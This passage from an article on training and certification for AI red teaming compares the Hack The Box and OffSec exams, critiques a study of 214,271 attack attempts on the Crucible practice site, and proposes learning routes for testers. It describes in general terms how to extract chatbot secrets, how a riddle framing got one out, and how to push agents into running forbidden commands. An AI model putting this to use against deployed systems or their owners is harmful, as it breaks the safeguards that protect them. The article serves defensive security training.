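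Belt advises learners to take every section in order. That makes sense for anyone who wants the certificate, since the exam covers the whole path. A tester whose clients rent their models could leave the gradient modules until later, because those clients don't give testers the weights and Microsoft's team found that simple attacks often work as well. The first evasion module is still worth taking early, because many guardrails are also classifiers and an outside attacker has a limited number of tries to get past them.

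### What the two examinations rehearse

Hack The Box's *HTB COAE Report* (2026), a template for candidates, shows that the exam closely follows a real engagement. Candidates test a fictional company's website, its tool server and a staging environment for its AI products. Their final report must include a severity rating, steps to reproduce each finding, and short-, medium- and long-term fixes. The exam gives candidates good practice in most phases of OWASP's Manual, from reconnaissance to reporting.

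Candidates get much less practice at planning because the template already lists the systems in scope. They also have nothing to retest because nobody carries out the repairs. The template has no field for the number of attempts. Candidates collect seven flags, but a client can't tell from one flag whether the attack succeeds every time or once in 200 tries.

Some of the template's exclusions would be unwise in real work. It excludes flaws in third-party libraries, such as the one in the old video component that Microsoft's testers exploited. It also excludes attacks that need much action from a user, so wearing down an employee who approves payments would probably not count.

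OffSec's exam puts more weight on conventional intrusion. According to OffSec, candidates attack two chains of three machines each, a separate machine with an AI weakness, and a domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. The published point values total 100 only if four of the six chained machines have AI weaknesses. In that case, one complete chain, the separate machine and the domain controller are worth at most 65 points. The pass mark is 75, so candidates need points from both chains to pass.

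The network also contains two machines with no deliberate weaknesses. This is useful because candidates, unlike FinBot learners, have to decide when to give up on a target.

OffSec requires a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat each attack by copying and pasting. That standard is sensible for network attacks, but a careful candidate attacking a language model would also record how many attempts each attack took. OffSec arranges its suggested report by attack chain and machine, which shows how an intruder got in. Hack The Box organises its template by system and finding, which is probably easier for a developer making the fixes to use.

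### What 214,271 attempts show about skill

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from Crucible, a free practice site run by the company Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, which included extracting a secret from a chatbot and getting an agent to run forbidden commands. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

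These rates count each person's result on each challenge once, however many attempts the person made. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, part of a free online course, presents the 69.5% as the "automated attack success rate", which could lead a learner to expect two out of three automated prompts to work.

The abstract also says that 5.2% of users employed automation. The results table covers 6,627 pairs of a person and a challenge, and 347 of them (5.2%) involved automation. The figure therefore seems to be a share of pairs, and the share of people who ever used automation could be higher or lower.

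The gap between the two solve rates doesn't show that a given tester would do better by automating. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones eight. The researchers also labelled nearly every session with ten or fewer requests as manual from the start, so someone who typed three prompts and lost interest counted as a manual failure. Another bias raises the manual solve rate. Few people write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so most of the easy successes count as manual. The data don't show which bias is larger.

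Mulla and colleagues recommend having people find promising ideas and software explore the variations. Their data only weakly support this, since people who used automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. The combined group may have done worse because its members turned to automation after failing by hand, which would mean they faced harder problems. An experiment that assigned methods at random could settle this.

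Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, but describes manual work as 5.2 times faster. Two language models helped identify automated sessions, and a session was supposed to count if either model flagged it. One model alone flagged 881, yet the final total is 868. Errors of this size are unlikely to remove a gap of 22 percentage points, but the speed figures are less reliable.

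Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which are now very old, so the solve rates are weak evidence about current products. Dreadnode also has an interest in the conclusion. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the company's newer product, an agent that turns a tester's goals into attack programs and runs them.

Two of the recorded sessions still illustrate what testers need to learn. In one, software got a hidden table out of a database chatbot on its 614th attempt, and few people would have had the patience to try that many times. In the other, a person got a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle. Mulla and colleagues also cite research by Nanna Inie and colleagues, which found that people attacking language models treat each prompt as a new puzzle.

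If software takes over routine attacks, beginners may lose the practice that prepares them for the rest of the work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should strengthen testers' skills and complement their judgement. It bases this on a comparison with content moderation, not on measurements of how testers learn.

Contest results are also a poor measure of skill, because some people who register never start and the organisers choose how hard the challenges are. According to SecurityBrief UK, fewer than half of the people who registered for a contest run by Hack The Box and HackerOne completed a challenge. Hack The Box treats this as evidence of a skills gap, which its courses would fill. On Crucible, where everyone in the data had made at least one attempt, 41.1% of users solved nothing.

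### Practical or multiple-choice?

A practical examination is better evidence than a multiple-choice test that someone can carry out an attack. A candidate who knows 60% of the answers in a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest from four options would expect to score 70%. Candidates can also recognise the definition of indirect prompt injection without being able to get an instruction through a real email system.

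Multiple-choice tests have advantages over practical exams. Examiners can cover 60 topics in an hour and mark every candidate the same way. OffSec's practical exam has eight scored targets, and a candidate who gets stuck early may never reach some of them. Chance also affects the result when the target is a language model, because a method that works can still fail a few times in a row, and the candidate may abandon it.

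Written questions are also a simple way to test judgement that neither practical examination covers well. Candidates could be asked to calculate the highest plausible success rate from a supplier's claim of no successes in 100 attempts, or to identify the system missing from a badly written scope. TryHackMe's AI1 partly does this, with a section in which candidates analyse the design of an AI system. A good examination would probably combine a practical attack with a short test of this kind.

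OffSec has staff watch candidates during its 24-hour exam. Belt describes Hack The Box's seven-day exam as unsupervised, so an employer can be less certain who did the work. But seven days is closer to the length of a small engagement and leaves time for a proper report.

OffSec encourages candidates to use AI throughout and warns that those who don't will find the examination extremely hard. This is realistic, but it makes the certificate harder to interpret, because a pass depends on both the candidate and the model they used. If models improve and the examination stays the same, it will become easier, and a certificate may require less skill to earn in 2028 than in 2026.

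Candidates learn more from feedback than from a mark. OffSec tells them only whether they passed, within ten business days. Under Hack The Box's general rules for its earlier exams, candidates who submit a report and fail get feedback and may try again.

### A route for a security tester

A penetration tester already knows how to map a system and write up a finding, and mainly lacks an understanding of how models behave.

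1. **Learn how models work.** The first two Hack The Box modules take about 16 hours. The tester is ready to move on after training a spam filter and explaining why its score on the training messages is too optimistic.
2. **Attack LLM applications.** The introduction to red teaming and the modules on prompt injection, output attacks, and applications and systems take about 28 hours, and FinBot provides further practice. The tester should then be able to trace an instruction from an email to an action, and name a check outside the model that would stop it.
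3. **Automate and measure.** The tester runs one attack 50 times on a practice system, with 50 harmless requests as a control, and checks a sample of the scanner's results by hand. Being able to explain every disagreement between the scanner and the logs shows readiness.
4. **Study the mathematics.** This covers the modules on data, evasion and privacy. Belt's test is to write the fast gradient sign method from a blank page, without copying the lab.
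5. **Complete a full assessment.** Either certificate would do, and so would a test of a colleague's application. The tester is ready for paid work when someone else can reproduce the findings from the report alone.

The third step needs some care because teaching material can be wrong about the tools. *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* says that the scanner garak fails a system, by default, when more than half of the attempts succeed, but its sample results mark success rates of 40% and 15% as failures. A learner who relied on the 50% limit could pass a shop chatbot that issued improper refunds in four out of ten attempts. The same module has a Promptfoo example for testing a shop's refund chatbot, but it sends the attacks to a plain Llama 3 model instead.

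### A route for a machine-learning engineer

An engineer who trains models can skip the first two modules and will find the evasion modules much easier. Such engineers usually lack experience of how an attacker gets from one small fault to another.

1. **Learn ordinary web security.** Hack The Box expects learners to know SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting (getting a victim's browser to run an attacker's code) before the later LLM modules. A suitable task is to find a practice website that shows one customer another customer's order, then repair it on the server.
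2. **Attack an agent.** GitHub's game is a good start because it is free and written for developers. After each of the five challenges, the engineer should be able to say which permission made the damage possible.
3. **Connect the model to the rest of the system.** The modules on output attacks and on applications and systems take about 16 hours. The engineer is ready to continue after making a model's output run as code in a test application, then changing the application so that the same output is harmless.
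4. **Write a scope and a report.** The engineer writes one page on what a test of the shop's assistant may touch and who must give permission. If an experienced tester finds no missing system or owner, the engineer can move on.
5. **Work through a conventional network.** This step is necessary only for OffSec's certificate or for similar work. Reaching the last machine in a practice network without hints would show that the engineer is ready for AI-300.

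Many engineers could stop after the fourth step and work alongside a penetration tester. Microsoft's team combines people with different backgrounds, and a small company may get more use from two partly trained specialists than from one person with both certificates.

### How long a certificate stays useful

OffSec awards two versions of its certificate. OSAI never expires, while OSAI+ expires after three years unless the holder completes further study. MITRE updates ATLAS every month, so even three years is a long time for a certificate in this field to remain valid.

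A tester's knowledge of specific attacks and tools goes out of date faster than their general method. A jailbreak may stop working when the developer updates the model, and a scanner's commands change with its next version. Habits such as asking who can write to an agent's memory, or running a control test, stay useful much longer. Belt found that years of ordinary penetration testing had already taught him the equivalent habits. A certificate is therefore better evidence of a person's general method than of their knowledge of current attacks, and its date matters.

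An employer can test current skill with a half-day exercise. The applicant attacks a practice agent such as FinBot, then writes a two-page report with the number of attempts and successes, and one fix outside the model. If the employer changes the model behind the agent for each round of hiring, applicants can't rely on memorised prompts.
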